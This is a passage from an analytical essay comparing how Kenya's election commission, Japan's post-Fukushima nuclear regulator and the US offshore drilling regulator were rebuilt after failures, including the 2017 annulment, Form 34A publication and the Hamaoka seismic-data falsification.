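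Some in Morena now see a problem with the powers they gave Taddei. El Financiero's *Ricardo Monreal propone quitar los 'superpoderes' de la presidencia del INE* (2026) reports that Monreal, a senior Morena legislator, has backed returning those powers to the full council. Four former heads of the institute, including Woldenberg and Ugalde, have urged the deputies to choose a new president by consensus.

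By late November there was no consensus on a new president for the institute. The governing bloc has 365 of the 500 deputies, enough to appoint one alone (Arellano, 2026, *Atorón para relevo en el INE empuja una definición por mayoría*). Otherwise the deputies could draw lots again, and if they failed, the Supreme Court would hold the draw. Sheinbaum says that attacks on the institute are meant to cast doubt on the 2027 vote, while opposition parties already expect to challenge the allocation of seats. If the bloc appoints a president alone, it will shut out parties with 27 percent of the chamber, a larger share than the 19 percent the PRD had when the other parties left it out in 2003.

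## Kenya's election commission after 2007, 2017 and 2022

Since 2007 Kenya has abolished one election commission, replaced the leaders of another, annulled a presidential election and put the results of nearly every polling station online. These attempts at recovery happened in one country and involved many of the same politicians, so they are easier to compare than reforms in different countries.

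### The count of 2007

About ten million Kenyans voted on 27 December 2007. Three days later the Electoral Commission of Kenya declared that President Mwai Kibaki had beaten Raila Odinga by about 232,000 votes. In the weeks of violence that followed, about 1,200 people died and 350,000 fled their homes.

Constituency officials sent their totals to Nairobi, where the commission added them up. It did not publish results by polling station. European Union observers reported that an official in the Molo constituency announced 50,145 votes for Kibaki, while the commission in Nairobi announced 75,261. The difference could have come from fraud or from correcting an incomplete count, but outsiders could not tell which. Within days the commission's chairman admitted he did not know whether Kibaki had won.

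A peace deal in February 2008 kept Kibaki as president, made Odinga prime minister and set up an outside inquiry under Johann Kriegler, a retired South African judge. Nation's *Kriegler’s verdict on elections* (2008) reports its main finding, that the election was so defective that nobody could ever establish the true result. The voter register contained about 1.2 million dead people, according to FIDH's *When 1,2 Million Dead People Were Registered to Vote in Kenya!*

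Kriegler concluded that the commission lacked the independence and competence to do its job. Kibaki had filled most of its seats without consulting the opposition, breaking a 1997 agreement between the parties. This left the opposition distrustful, like the party that Mexico's other parties shut out in 2003. Public trust had also collapsed, from 60 percent of Kenyans in 2006 to 24 percent in 2008, according to Gallup surveys. Even among the Kikuyu, Kibaki's own ethnic group, fewer than half trusted the commission to be independent. Kriegler recommended an overhaul, and Parliament abolished the commission in December 2008.

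According to Pambazuka News' *Unfinished business from Kriegler’s IREC*, the inquiry never summoned many of the commissioners and staff who had run the national tally, or the local officials behind complaints in 49 constituencies. It therefore explained how the system had failed better than it identified who had altered what. This may have made the findings easier to endorse for Kibaki and Odinga, who now shared a government, but it let individual officials avoid hard questions.

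### The interim commission and its successor

The Interim Independent Electoral Commission took over in 2009 under Issack Hassan, a lawyer. It compiled a new voter register instead of repairing the old one, and it began sending results electronically. Its main test was the August 2010 referendum on a new constitution, which passed with 66.9 percent of the vote.

ELOG, a coalition of Kenyan observer groups, checked that result with a parallel count. It placed trained observers at a random sample of 502 polling stations and added up the official counts there. The American democracy organisation NDI reported that the estimate closely matched the commission's figure. Leaders of the losing campaign, including William Ruto, conceded. This was good evidence of trust, but the test was easy because no plausible counting error could have reversed a gap of 36 percentage points.

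The Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) replaced the interim body in 2011, with Hassan still in charge. At the 2013 election, many of its electronic devices for identifying voters failed, and so did its system for sending results. Uhuru Kenyatta avoided a second round against Odinga by only about 8,000 votes. The Supreme Court upheld the result, but many of Odinga's supporters did not accept it.

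In December 2014 a London court convicted a British printing company of bribing officials in Kenya, some of them at the interim commission, to win contracts. The bribery took place while the interim commission was building its good reputation, so public confidence was a poor guide to its conduct. The Standard's *Survey shows waning confidence in IEBC*, published while Hassan still led the commission, reported that 16 percent of voters had a lot of confidence in it and 28 percent had none. After deadly street protests in 2016, the commissioners agreed to leave early in return for compensation. Their successors, under Wafula Chebukati, took office about seven months before the next election.

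### Why the court annulled the election of August 2017

In Kenya, officials at each polling station count the ballots and write the result on a Form 34A. A constituency official adds up those results on a Form 34B, and the commission adds up the totals from the 290 constituencies. By 2017 the law also required the commission to send every presidential Form 34A electronically to the constituency and national centres, check the results, and publish the forms online.

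On 11 August Chebukati declared that Kenyatta had won a second term by about 1.4 million votes. Odinga challenged the result, and on 1 September the judges annulled it by four votes to two. It was the first time an African court had overturned a president's election. The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons for the annulment.

The first problem was the transmission of results. When Chebukati declared the result, the commission had not received results from 11,883 of 40,883 polling stations. Four days later it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 stations, which represented up to 3.5 million votes, more than twice the winning margin. The commission's lawyer said it had relied on the constituency totals and that the figures sent from polling stations were mere "statistics". The judges replied that nobody could have verified the constituency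 totals without the polling station forms.

The commission blamed poor mobile coverage at about 11,000 polling stations. The judges rejected this explanation because the commission must have known about the gaps well before the vote. Many of the stations were also in counties with decent roads, so officials could have driven to a place with a signal within a few hours.

The second reason was that the commission refused to open its computer system. Odinga alleged that hackers had changed the results. On 28 August the court ordered the commission to let both sides inspect its servers and its logs, the automatic records of who had entered the system and when. Instead the commission supplied a hard disk of logs copied beforehand and would not disclose their source. It gave partial live access late the next afternoon, but the parties could not open the logs. It also withheld its firewall settings,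 citing security, but the court's two computing experts found that reason unconvincing.

The judges therefore held the missing evidence against the commission. They concluded, without deciding which, that outsiders had broken into the system, officials had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled transmission and could not verify its own figures. Ndungu (2017) dissented in *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, arguing that the failures were not deliberate and should not displace the voters' choice.

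The objection is serious because the majority did not show that Odinga had won or that anybody had changed a vote. But only the commission held the records that could have settled the matter, and letting a body benefit from withholding its records would encourage it to withhold them.

### Annulment as a route to recovery

The annulment showed that the Supreme Court could rule against a sitting president, but it did little to repair the commission. The constitution required a new election within 60 days, which left almost no time to replace staff or systems. Odinga demanded changes, did not get them and withdrew. One commissioner fled to New York and resigned a week before the vote, and Chebukati admitted that he could not guarantee a credible election. On 26 October Kenyatta won 98 percent of the vote on a turnout of about 39 percent, half that of August. Three more commissioners resigned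 in April 2018, leaving the commission with three of its seven members until September 2021.

Malawi's court-ordered rerun went better than Kenya's. In February 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the May 2019 presidential election, in which officials had altered many result sheets, some with correction fluid, and ordered a new vote within 150 days. The commission's chair resigned, the other commissioners' terms ended, and a new commission under the judge Chifundo Kachale took over about two weeks before the rerun in June. The opposition candidate, Lazarus Chakwera, won with about 59 percent, and in 2025 he conceded defeat to the man he had beaten in 2020. The new commission may have made the rerun more credible, but it had little time to change anything. The court had also ruled that a winner needed more than half the vote, which gave opposition parties a reason to unite, and a clear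 result is easier to accept. Malawi's opposition took part in the rerun, while Odinga boycotted Kenya's.

### Results that anyone could add up

In 2022 Kenya's commission met the legal requirement for transmitting polling-station results that it had failed to meet in 2017. After the count, the officer at each polling station photographed the results form, Form 34A, with an electronic device that sent the image to a public website. Party agents witnessed the form and received carbon copies. By early afternoon on the day after the vote, the website held forms from 44,768 of 46,229 stations, according to The Star's *44,768 Forms 34A submitted to IEBC by 12 pm* (2022).

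Suppose a constituency has three polling stations and two candidates, A and B, and a corrupt constituency official moves 150 votes from B to A:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Station 1, Form 34A | 310 | 190 |
| Station 2, Form 34A | 140 | 360 |
| Station 3, Form 34A | 250 | 230 |
| True total | 700 | 780 |
| Total the official writes on Form 34B | 850 | 630 |

Both totals come to 1,480 votes, so nothing looks wrong on the constituency form. But anyone who adds up the three station forms will find that B won. To hide the change, the official would also have to alter a station's form, say by changing Station 2 to 290 and 210. B's agent would still have a carbon copy showing 140 and 360, and members of the public might have saved the original image. Kenyans.co.ke's *IEBC Portal* notes that if the two forms differ, the polling station's form prevails. Comparing the forms would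 have exposed the Mexican official who allegedly changed 73 votes to 730 in 1988, because it works whenever somebody changes the figures after they leave the polling station.

Checking the forms can't detect fraud that happens before anyone fills them in. If someone at Station 1 slips 100 extra ballots for A into the box, the form will show 410 votes to 190, every copy will agree, and the constituency total will match the forms. A recount would also find 410 ballots for A. Comparing the 600 ballots with the 500 voters who checked in would expose the fraud, unless someone had also checked in 100 people who never came. The forms also can't show whether anyone bribed or threatened voters.

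### The dispute of 2022

On 15 August 2022 Chebukati declared that Ruto had beaten Odinga by 50.49 percent to 48.85, a margin of about 233,000 votes. Ruto avoided a second round by about 70,000 votes. Minutes earlier, four of the seven commissioners had disowned the result at a Nairobi hotel, calling the final stage of the count "opaque". The next day they complained that the candidates' percentages added up to 100.01, and claimed that the extra 0.01 percent represented about 142,000 votes. In fact 0.01 percent of the valid vote was about 1,400 votes, and the discrepancy came from rounding.

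Odinga and others went to court again, and this time the commission gave their experts supervised access to its servers. The Supreme Court of Kenya unanimously upheld the result in *Odinga & 16 others v Ruto & 10 others* (2022). Court staff had compared original forms with the online images and found that they matched. They had also recounted ballots from 88 stations and found small discrepancies at four, two of which affected a candidate's total by one vote each.

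The published forms also helped expose false evidence. Odinga's lawyers had submitted copies of forms that they said came from party agents and showed different results. These copies matched neither the original forms nor those on the website, and one of Odinga's agents swore that the form submitted for his station was not the one he had sent to the party.

The judges gave the four commissioners' protest little weight because the four had taken part in checking and announcing results until the last moment and offered no document showing that the declared figures were wrong. The judges did agree with them that the chairman had no legal power to exclude other commissioners from checking the results. They also found a "serious malaise" in the commission's governance, but refused to cancel millions of votes over a quarrel among its members.

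The ruling is convincing about how votes were tallied but less convincing about earlier stages of the election. Eighty-eight stations are a tiny share of 46,000, though the challengers had a strong incentive to pick the most suspicious ones. At 235 stations the identification devices had failed and officials used paper registers, which made it harder to check the number of ballots against the number of voters. The judges had no good evidence of ballot stuffing, but they could not have ruled it out from the published forms.

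### What public data did for trust

Publishing the forms changed how people argued about the result. In 2007 disputes over a total rested on officials' conflicting claims, whereas in 2022 a challenger had to name a polling station and explain why its form was wrong. Nation's *Sample of IEBC forms 34A reveals errors in presidential tally* describes how journalists, without needing the commission's permission, examined 233 of the forms and found votes they could not account for. They did not show that the errors favoured one candidate or changed the outcome.

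However, the right to add up the votes was of limited use to people without the staff to do it. The commission published images of the forms rather than a spreadsheet, and gave no running total. The Star's *Why media fails unified tally of presidential results* (2022) points out that newsrooms had no budget for clerks and statisticians like the commission's. News organisations processed the forms in different orders, so for a time some showed Ruto ahead and others Odinga. The parallel count put Ruto at 50.7 percent, close to the official figure, but its margin of error of about two points was too large to identify the winner of such a close race.

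The forms did not persuade Odinga, who said he respected the court's decision but disagreed with it. In 2023 he led protests in which he demanded that the commission open its servers, although experts for his side had already inspected them under the court's supervision. There was nothing like the killing of 2007, but the published forms were not the only reason. Kenya also had a new constitution and a more trusted Supreme Court, and Ruto had allies among ethnic groups that had fought each other in 2007.

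Public data can show that a sum is right, and a fair-minded loser may accept that. It is less useful against distrust of the people who ran the election, and in 2022 most of the commissioners were themselves telling the public not to believe the result. (Published evidence from AI testing will have a similar limit, since outsiders can check the calculations without knowing whether the test was sound.)

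### The empty commission

The commission then lost all its members. Three of the four dissenters resigned in December 2022, and President Ruto removed the fourth, Irene Masit, after a tribunal found against her. The terms of Chebukati and his two allies ended in January 2023. Politicians disagreed about who should sit on the panel that selects commissioners, the government and opposition negotiated a new law, and court cases caused further delay. A new chairman, Erastus Ethekon, and six other commissioners took office in July 2025, after Kenya had gone more than two years without a functioning commission.

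Staff kept the offices open, but they could not call elections without commissioners. Voters in Banissa, a northern constituency whose member of parliament died in March 2023, had no representative until a by-election in November 2025. The commission also missed a constitutional deadline in 2024 for reviewing constituency boundaries. The vacancies on the commission resulted partly from existing distrust, since neither side wanted the other to choose the commissioners. They also left the new commissioners with about two years to clear a backlog and then prepare for a general election. Protecting commissioners from removal could not have prevented this, because it does not fill empty seats.

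### Preparing for 2027

Kenya's next general election is due on 10 August 2027, with a projected register of about 28.5 million voters (Kihaki, *IEBC steps up 2027 election preparations as voter registration hits 2.94 million*). In August 2026 the commission suspended its purchases of ballot papers and election technology after a complaint to the procurement review board (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). The technology contract, worth 17.6 billion shillings, has also been challenged separately in court (Gitonga, *Court certifies urgent petition challenging IEBC's Sh17.6b election tech tender*, 2026). Opposition politicians and civil society groups have objected to the possible choice of Miru Systems as supplier (Thiong’o, *IEBC under pressure as opposition, civil society challenge Miru Systems tender*). The commission still had no permanent chief executive when Gachane reported on litigation over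 the recruitment (*IEBC faces mounting challenges as 2027 election preparations fall behind schedule*).

In November 2026 the commission warned that the legal disputes could delay the vote (Diarra, 2026, *Kenya's Election Body Warns of Court Delays*). Competitors also challenged the previous technology contract, which the commission signed in late November 2021, less than nine months before the 2022 vote. The timetable is therefore tight but not yet hopeless. Under the rule the Supreme Court applied in 2022, the technology must be in place 120 days before the vote, which means by 12 April 2027.

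## Japan's nuclear regulator after Fukushima

Japan abolished its nuclear regulator after the accident at Fukushima, as Kenya had abolished its election commission after the violence that followed the 2007 vote. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which had supervised the plant, closed in September 2012. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), has now lasted longer than NISA did.

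### NISA and its ministry

NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials changed posts within the ministry every few years, so an official who ordered an expensive shutdown might soon work for the colleagues whose policy it had disrupted. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan has tested whether agencies with several missions generally perform worse, but in NISA's case there is direct evidence of what went wrong.

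*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), commissioned by Japan's parliament after the accident, found that NISA, the nuclear regulator at the time, asked operators about their intentions whenever it was about to introduce a rule. In the plainest example, NISA told operators that they did not need to plan for a station blackout, the loss of all mains and backup power that later led to the meltdowns, on the grounds that it was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked the operators to write the report justifying this.

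NISA was just as passive about earthquakes and tsunamis. After new seismic guidelines came out in 2006, it told operators to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO's final reports were due in June 2009, but the company moved its own deadline to January 2016. Its early checks had shown that many parts of Fukushima Daiichi needed strengthening, yet by March 2011 it had strengthened nothing at the three reactors that melted down. NISA knew this and did not insist on the work. NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the plant, but NISA did not tell TEPCO to fix this. It also did not publish or keep records of its assessments of the plant's tsunami defences, so outsiders had no way of finding out about the problem.

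The Japanese case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict test of capture than most of the earlier cases. The 2006 guidelines set a definite standard, NISA let TEPCO ignore it, and the power companies' federation lobbied hard against compulsory measures for severe accidents. How much of the failure the lobbying caused remains uncertain. NISA had its own reasons to go along, since it had long assured the public that the plants were safe and a tough new rule would have suggested otherwise. The commission also blamed a lack of expertise, which left officials dependent on the companies. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced the disaster to Japanese habits of obedience and groupism. That explanation is hard to test, and British and American bank supervisors, who did not share those habits, also deferred to the firms they oversaw.

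### Why the commission's powers mattered

The commission had ten members from outside the government and could request documents from anyone involved. If a body refused, the commission could ask the Diet to use its investigative powers. It was the first inquiry in Japan's constitutional history with this kind of independence. NISA ignored several requests for the papers on station blackout and handed them over only when the commission invoked its legal right to them. Without that right, the commission would probably not have obtained the best evidence of capture.

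The commission interviewed 1,167 people and broadcast all but the first of its 19 meetings online. It was much more thorough than Kenya's Kriegler inquiry, which never summoned many of the officials who had run the vote count. But the commission could not settle engineering questions by obtaining documents. It suspected that the earthquake had damaged one reactor before the tsunami arrived, but nobody could go inside to check. Later studies by the NRA and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, found little support for this.

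The commission warned that renaming institutions and replacing people would not be enough. It asked for a regulator independent of operators, politicians and the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and for a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee that regulator. The lower house set up such a committee in 2013.

### The design of 2012

A law passed in June 2012 gave the new regulator much stronger formal independence. The prime minister appoints the NRA's chairman and four commissioners for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and can remove them only for stated causes. The NRA makes decisions in its own name. It belongs administratively to the environment ministry, which does not promote nuclear power.

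To change officials' incentives, the law also included a "no-return rule", which prevents the NRA's staff from moving back to offices that promote nuclear power. The commission wanted no exceptions, but the law allowed some during the first five years. The rule does not restrict moves from those offices to the NRA. In July 2022, former industry ministry officials held all three top posts in the NRA's secretariat for the first time.

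The NRA holds its regular meetings in public, streams them and publishes records of its dealings with power companies. This responds directly to NISA's habit of keeping no records.

The most important change was probably the requirement, in force from July 2013, that every existing reactor meet new standards before it could run again. NISA had lacked a clear legal power to impose new standards on old plants, so it relied on persuasion, and TEPCO kept earning money from running reactors while it put off upgrades. Because all of Japan's reactors had shut down within 14 months of the accident, operators now lost money until they satisfied the regulator. If officials hesitated, the company lost income while its reactor stayed shut, whereas hesitation at NISA had left the public exposed to risk.

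### Too strict, too distant or too friendly

Florentine Koppenborg, in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* (2023), argues that the NRA resisted capture and in doing so changed the economics of nuclear power. Its standards forced companies to pay for sea walls, backup power and stronger buildings. The NRA also widened the zone around each plant in which towns must prepare for an accident, from about 10 to 30 kilometres. This gave more communities a stake in whether a reactor restarted, and opponents brought lawsuits that added costs and delays. Governments that wanted more nuclear power could not simply order it, and companies retired eleven reactors outside Fukushima prefecture instead of upgrading them.

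High costs are evidence that the industry did not get its way, but not that every requirement was worth the money. Suzuki, in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, accuses the NRA of setting "homework", in which the regulator issues demands, the company completes them, and everybody treats passing as proof of safety. In Suzuki's view, this discourages companies from looking for dangers the regulator has not thought of and so creates a new myth of absolute safety. George Apostolakis, a former American nuclear regulator, told Suzuki's team that the NRA had isolated itself to prove its independence. Suzuki would rather have the NRA set goals, let companies work out how to meet them, and talk with them much more.

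Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, defended holding every discussion with operators in public by saying that people would otherwise suspect a deal. A company is unlikely to admit in front of cameras that it finds a rule confusing or can't afford to comply. But NISA and the operators had used private discussions to weaken the rules. The NRA has not always followed Tanaka's principle. Suzuki cites press reports that commissioners met officials behind closed doors to settle a policy on volcanic ash before discussing it in public.

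Anti-nuclear campaigners make the opposite complaint. Mitsuta (2026), of Friends of the Earth Japan, says in *劣化する原子力規制* ("Deteriorating nuclear regulation") that the NRA now meets repeatedly with an industry association but never with critical experts or citizens' groups, and that it coaches companies through their reviews. Mitsuta also objects that the NRA has given operators more time to build backup facilities against terrorist attacks. In 2019 the NRA had refused to extend the deadline, and a reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down the following March because its facility was late.

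Suzuki and Mitsuta may both be partly right, because they describe different years. Suzuki's interviews date from 2019 and 2020. Shinsuke Yamanaka became chairman in September 2022 and promised more dialogue at his first press conference, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *山中伸介委員長就任会見* (2022).

The clearest sign of a softer approach concerns old reactors. The 2012 law limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one extension of up to 20. When the government wanted reactors to run longer, Yamanaka said the limit was a matter of energy policy on which the NRA was not in a position to comment, as the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力規制委員会記者会見録* (2022) records. In December 2022 it emerged that NRA staff had met officials from the industry ministry's energy agency at least seven times before the commissioners took up the subject. Two months later the commissioners approved a new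 system of checks on ageing reactors by four votes to one. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari dissented, objecting that no new scientific knowledge called for the change. In 2023 the Diet moved the age limit into a law that the industry ministry administers and let companies exclude some of the time reactors had spent shut down from the limit.

The 40-year limit is arguably a political choice, since reactors do not suddenly become unsafe at that age, and the NRA still has to approve each old reactor. The private meetings are harder to defend, because officials from the regulator and the ministry that promotes nuclear power worked out a position together even though the law had separated the two bodies.

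### The refusal of Tsuruga-2

The best test of the NRA's conduct is its refusal to let the Tsuruga-2 reactor restart. The reactor belongs to the Japan Atomic Power Company. According to Nuclear Engineering International, five big power companies were paying it about ¥90 billion ($585 million) a year even though none of its reactors was running. The refusal therefore hurt much of the industry.

The standards forbid placing important safety equipment on top of a fault that may be active. NRA experts concluded in 2013 that a fault under Tsuruga-2 was active, but the company disagreed and applied for a review in 2015. In 2020 the NRA learned that the company had rewritten its descriptions of rock samples. Jiji Press' *敦賀原発の審査再開へ 地質データ書き換えで中断* (2022) reports that some entries had changed without explanation from "unconsolidated", which suggested recent movement, to "consolidated". The company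 said it had updated them after closer study, and the NRA found no proof of intent. The documents also contained more than 1,000 errors. The NRA suspended the review twice before completing it.

In July 2024 the NRA's reviewers concluded that they could not rule out that a nearby fault had moved in the last 120,000 years or so, or that it continued beneath the reactor. On 28 August the commissioners approved a draft refusal, the first under the 2013 standards, and they made it final that November. JAIF, an industry association, reported that one commissioner, Tomoyuki Sugiyama, acknowledged that the evidence lay in a grey area. The company lost because it had to show that the site was safe and could not. In the Vioxx case, the FDA had placed the burden of proof the other way round.

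The decision shows that the NRA can refuse a powerful applicant, though it was patient with this one. A stricter regulator might have rejected the application when it found the rewritten records. The company may apply again. By the time of the refusal, the NRA had approved 17 of the 27 reactors it had reviewed, and most of the others were still waiting. That count is a poor measure of leniency, because companies had to make expensive improvements to win approval.

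### The falsified data at Hamaoka

The NRA did worse at detecting manipulated data at Hamaoka, a coastal plant in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. In September 2023, the NRA accepted the company's estimate of the strongest shaking the reactors might have to withstand, on which their design depends. ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* gives the estimate as 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration due to gravity.

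Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees first chose the wave they wanted, then picked 19 others that made it look average. A contractor had produced more than 1,000 waves for them to choose from, and in some cases nearly 30,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

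An example with invented numbers shows why the trick was hard to see. Suppose 1,000 simulated waves have an average strength of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 150. If the company draws 20 at random, their average will fall within about 70 gal of 1,000 roughly 19 times in 20. An employee who wants a lower figure can choose a wave of 850 gal and add 19 others spread evenly around it. An honest draw would produce an average that low only about four times in a million. But the reviewer sees only the chosen 20, with the "representative" wave neatly in the middle, and has no idea that anything is wrong. To find out, the reviewer would need the other 980 waves or would have to run some simulations independently. (The salmonella rules that allowed repeat testing had the same weakness.)

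The NRA learned of the fraud from a whistleblower. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reports that the tip arrived in February 2025 through a reporting channel under the reactor safety law. The NRA started questioning Chubu Electric that May, and the company confirmed the misconduct in December. The NRA suspended the review later that month, and the company made the matter public on 5 January 2026. At the NRA's next meeting, commissioner Koshun Yamaoka said that in research this would count as fabrication or falsification, according to Adnkronos' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*.

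NRA inspectors then learned that, after the questioning began, Chubu had gathered and rewritten data for 69 of the 225 data sets under investigation. In September a committee of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. The committee thought that pressure from Chubu's leadership to restart the reactors quickly had driven employees to cheat.

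Judged by its results, the NRA's review failed, because it accepted a falsified estimate after examining the application for about nine years. The NRA also had a warning, since the trouble with Tsuruga-2's rock samples surfaced three years before it accepted the Hamaoka figure. Suzuki's complaint about homework fits Chubu's behaviour quite well, since employees were trying to pass the review rather than produce an accurate estimate. But Suzuki's remedy would give companies more responsibility for their own safety analysis, and the falsified Hamaoka estimate came from Chubu's own analysis.

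The NRA handled the tip much better than its predecessors had handled an earlier one. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric reported that the company had falsified inspection records. Regulators gave the engineer's name to TEPCO, and the public heard nothing for two years. The NRA kept its source secret, breaking its own practice of publishing its dealings with companies to do so. It then pursued the case until Chubu admitted the misconduct. The Hamaoka reactors did not endanger anyone by running on false data, because they had been shut since 2011 and still lacked final approval.

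Yamanaka had signalled that the NRA might reject the applications outright. Chubu announced in September that it would withdraw them, though it intends to apply again. Its president and chairman resigned. The company disciplined seven former executives in November, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). The penalties were mild. For example, Chubu asked the former chairman to voluntarily return half of six months' pay.

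### Outside reviewers and borrowed staff

A team of foreign regulators was reviewing the NRA while it dealt with Hamaoka. The IAEA organises such peer reviews at a government's invitation. The team compares the country's laws, staffing and procedures with international standards, and returns some years later to see what has changed.

In Japan, these peer reviews helped a regulator that wanted to improve, but did not expose an earlier one that industry had captured. In 2007, four years before Fukushima, a mission judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency. It also criticised Japan's inspection system, but the government did nothing about it, a Japanese regulator told the press (Associated Press, *IAEA*, 2016). The next full mission, in 2016, credited the NRA with independence and transparency but called for stronger technical competence (IAEA, 2016). It raised the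 problem of inspections again, and this time Japan changed the law. From 2020, inspectors could go anywhere in a plant at any time. After a follow-up visit that year, the IAEA asked for further work on the NRA's management system and on protecting workers from radiation.

The IAEA's latest review mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the agency sent its final report on 6 May (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). Ambassador Kaifu Atsushi told the IAEA Board of Governors that the mission had confirmed that Japan had further strengthened its regulatory framework (*Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2026). Kaifu represents the government under review, which had every reason to stress the praise. A good report is also compatible with what happened at Hamaoka, because a two-week review of a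 country's regulatory system is not designed to catch one company's false data.

Competence is also the usual argument for secondment, the temporary placement of a company's employee in the regulator. In January 2026 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear group in Tokyo, complained that the NRA had placed people from regulated companies and their subcontractors in its licensing departments, regional offices and research. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) says that their number has grown significantly since 2012, but concedes that they are not a large share of the NRA's 1,064 staff. The rules also bar them from work related to their own employer and from posts where they might approve its applications.

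Those rules address the most obvious conflict of interest but leave others. An engineer on loan from one power company can still review another, and most of the companies want the same standards relaxed. The engineer also expects to go back, which is the incentive that the no-return rule removes for ministry officials. CNIC does not show that a secondee influenced any decision. Banning secondment altogether would deprive the regulator of expertise, and the parliamentary commission thought that NISA's ignorance had made it easy to capture. It would be safer to keep secondees in research and training and hire permanent engineers for licensing.

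### Conduct and public trust

It is hard to tell how far the NRA has won the public's trust, because the best-known polls measure support for nuclear power, not trust in its regulator. In a February 2023 poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, 51 percent of respondents favoured restarting reactors and 42 percent were opposed, the first majority in favour since the accident. But ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026) links the growing acceptance to fuel costs and reports that opinion remains divided over safety. Someone can support a restart because electricity is expensive without believing that the NRA has made the plant safe.

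Lawsuits show more directly how people who stand to lose from the NRA's decisions see it. Residents have repeatedly gone to court to stop reactors that the NRA had approved, and some have won, at least for a time. In March 2016 a court in Otsu barred two reactors at the Takahama plant from operating, one of which was running. A higher court reversed the order a year later. In December 2020 an Osaka court cancelled the NRA's approval of two reactors at Ohi because the NRA had not properly examined how far an earthquake might exceed the average estimate. The government appealed. Lawsuits come from the most determined opponents, so they don't measure general opinion, but the Ohi judges were worried about the same kind of estimate that later proved false at Hamaoka.

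Part of the gap between the NRA's conduct and its public standing comes from how officials talk about safety. In 2014 Tanaka announced that the Sendai plant met the new standards but added that he would not call it safe. This was honest, since no reactor is free of risk. Ministers, however, justified restarts by saying that the NRA had confirmed the plants' safety under the strictest standards in the world. A resident could reasonably conclude that nobody was taking responsibility for deciding whether the plants were safe.

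The public may also find it hard to appreciate the NRA's better decisions. Refusing to let Tsuruga-2 restart meant telling people that a reactor had run for 24 years on ground that might not be safe. At Hamaoka, the NRA protected its source and got Chubu to admit what it had done, but most people will remember that the NRA had first accepted the false figure. Chubu's next application will show whether the NRA now asks to see all the seismic waves the company simulates.

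## The US offshore drilling regulator after Deepwater Horizon

Japan's parliament passed a law that separated nuclear safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. The United States made a similar change to its oversight of offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon, but through an order signed by one official. In July 2026 another official signed an order that reversed most of the change.

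### One agency with three jobs

Companies that drill in American federal waters lease the seabed from the government and pay it a share of what they produce. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, sold the leases, collected the money and policed safety on the rigs. It had about 1,600 staff by 2010.

Putting offshore work under a single agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), began as a reform, though it later looked like an obvious mistake. Before 1982 two agencies shared the work, and a congressional committee blamed the division for neglect, duplication and turf wars. One of them, the US Geological Survey, was mainly a scientific body, and an outside panel estimated that its poor royalty collection lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carrigan traces this history in *Reform in Real Time* and finds that none of the bills to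 reorganise the MMS before the disaster would have broken it up.

The MMS had a reputation for being too close to industry. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported that nine employees had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies, and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But these employees worked on revenue, not drilling safety.

### The blowout and the split

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The well leaked for almost three months and released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil. That was about 40 times as much as all drilling in federal waters had spilled in the previous 35 years.

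Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, signed the order to divide the MMS on 19 May, 29 days after the explosion. Oil was still flowing from the well, and the presidential commission on the spill would not report until the following January. The revenue staff left first, in October 2010, to form the Office of Natural Resources Revenue. Leasing and safety were harder to separate, so they stayed together in an interim agency for another year. *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight* (Rusco, 2017) dates the final separation to 1 October 2011, when the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over drilling permits, inspections and safety rules.

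The separation was incomplete. A task force identified 49 ways in which BOEM and BSEE still depended on each other, and arranged for them to keep working together. They shared a computer system and an office in New Orleans, where a senior official expected staff to "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Both bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary, so one political appointee still oversaw both leasing and safety.

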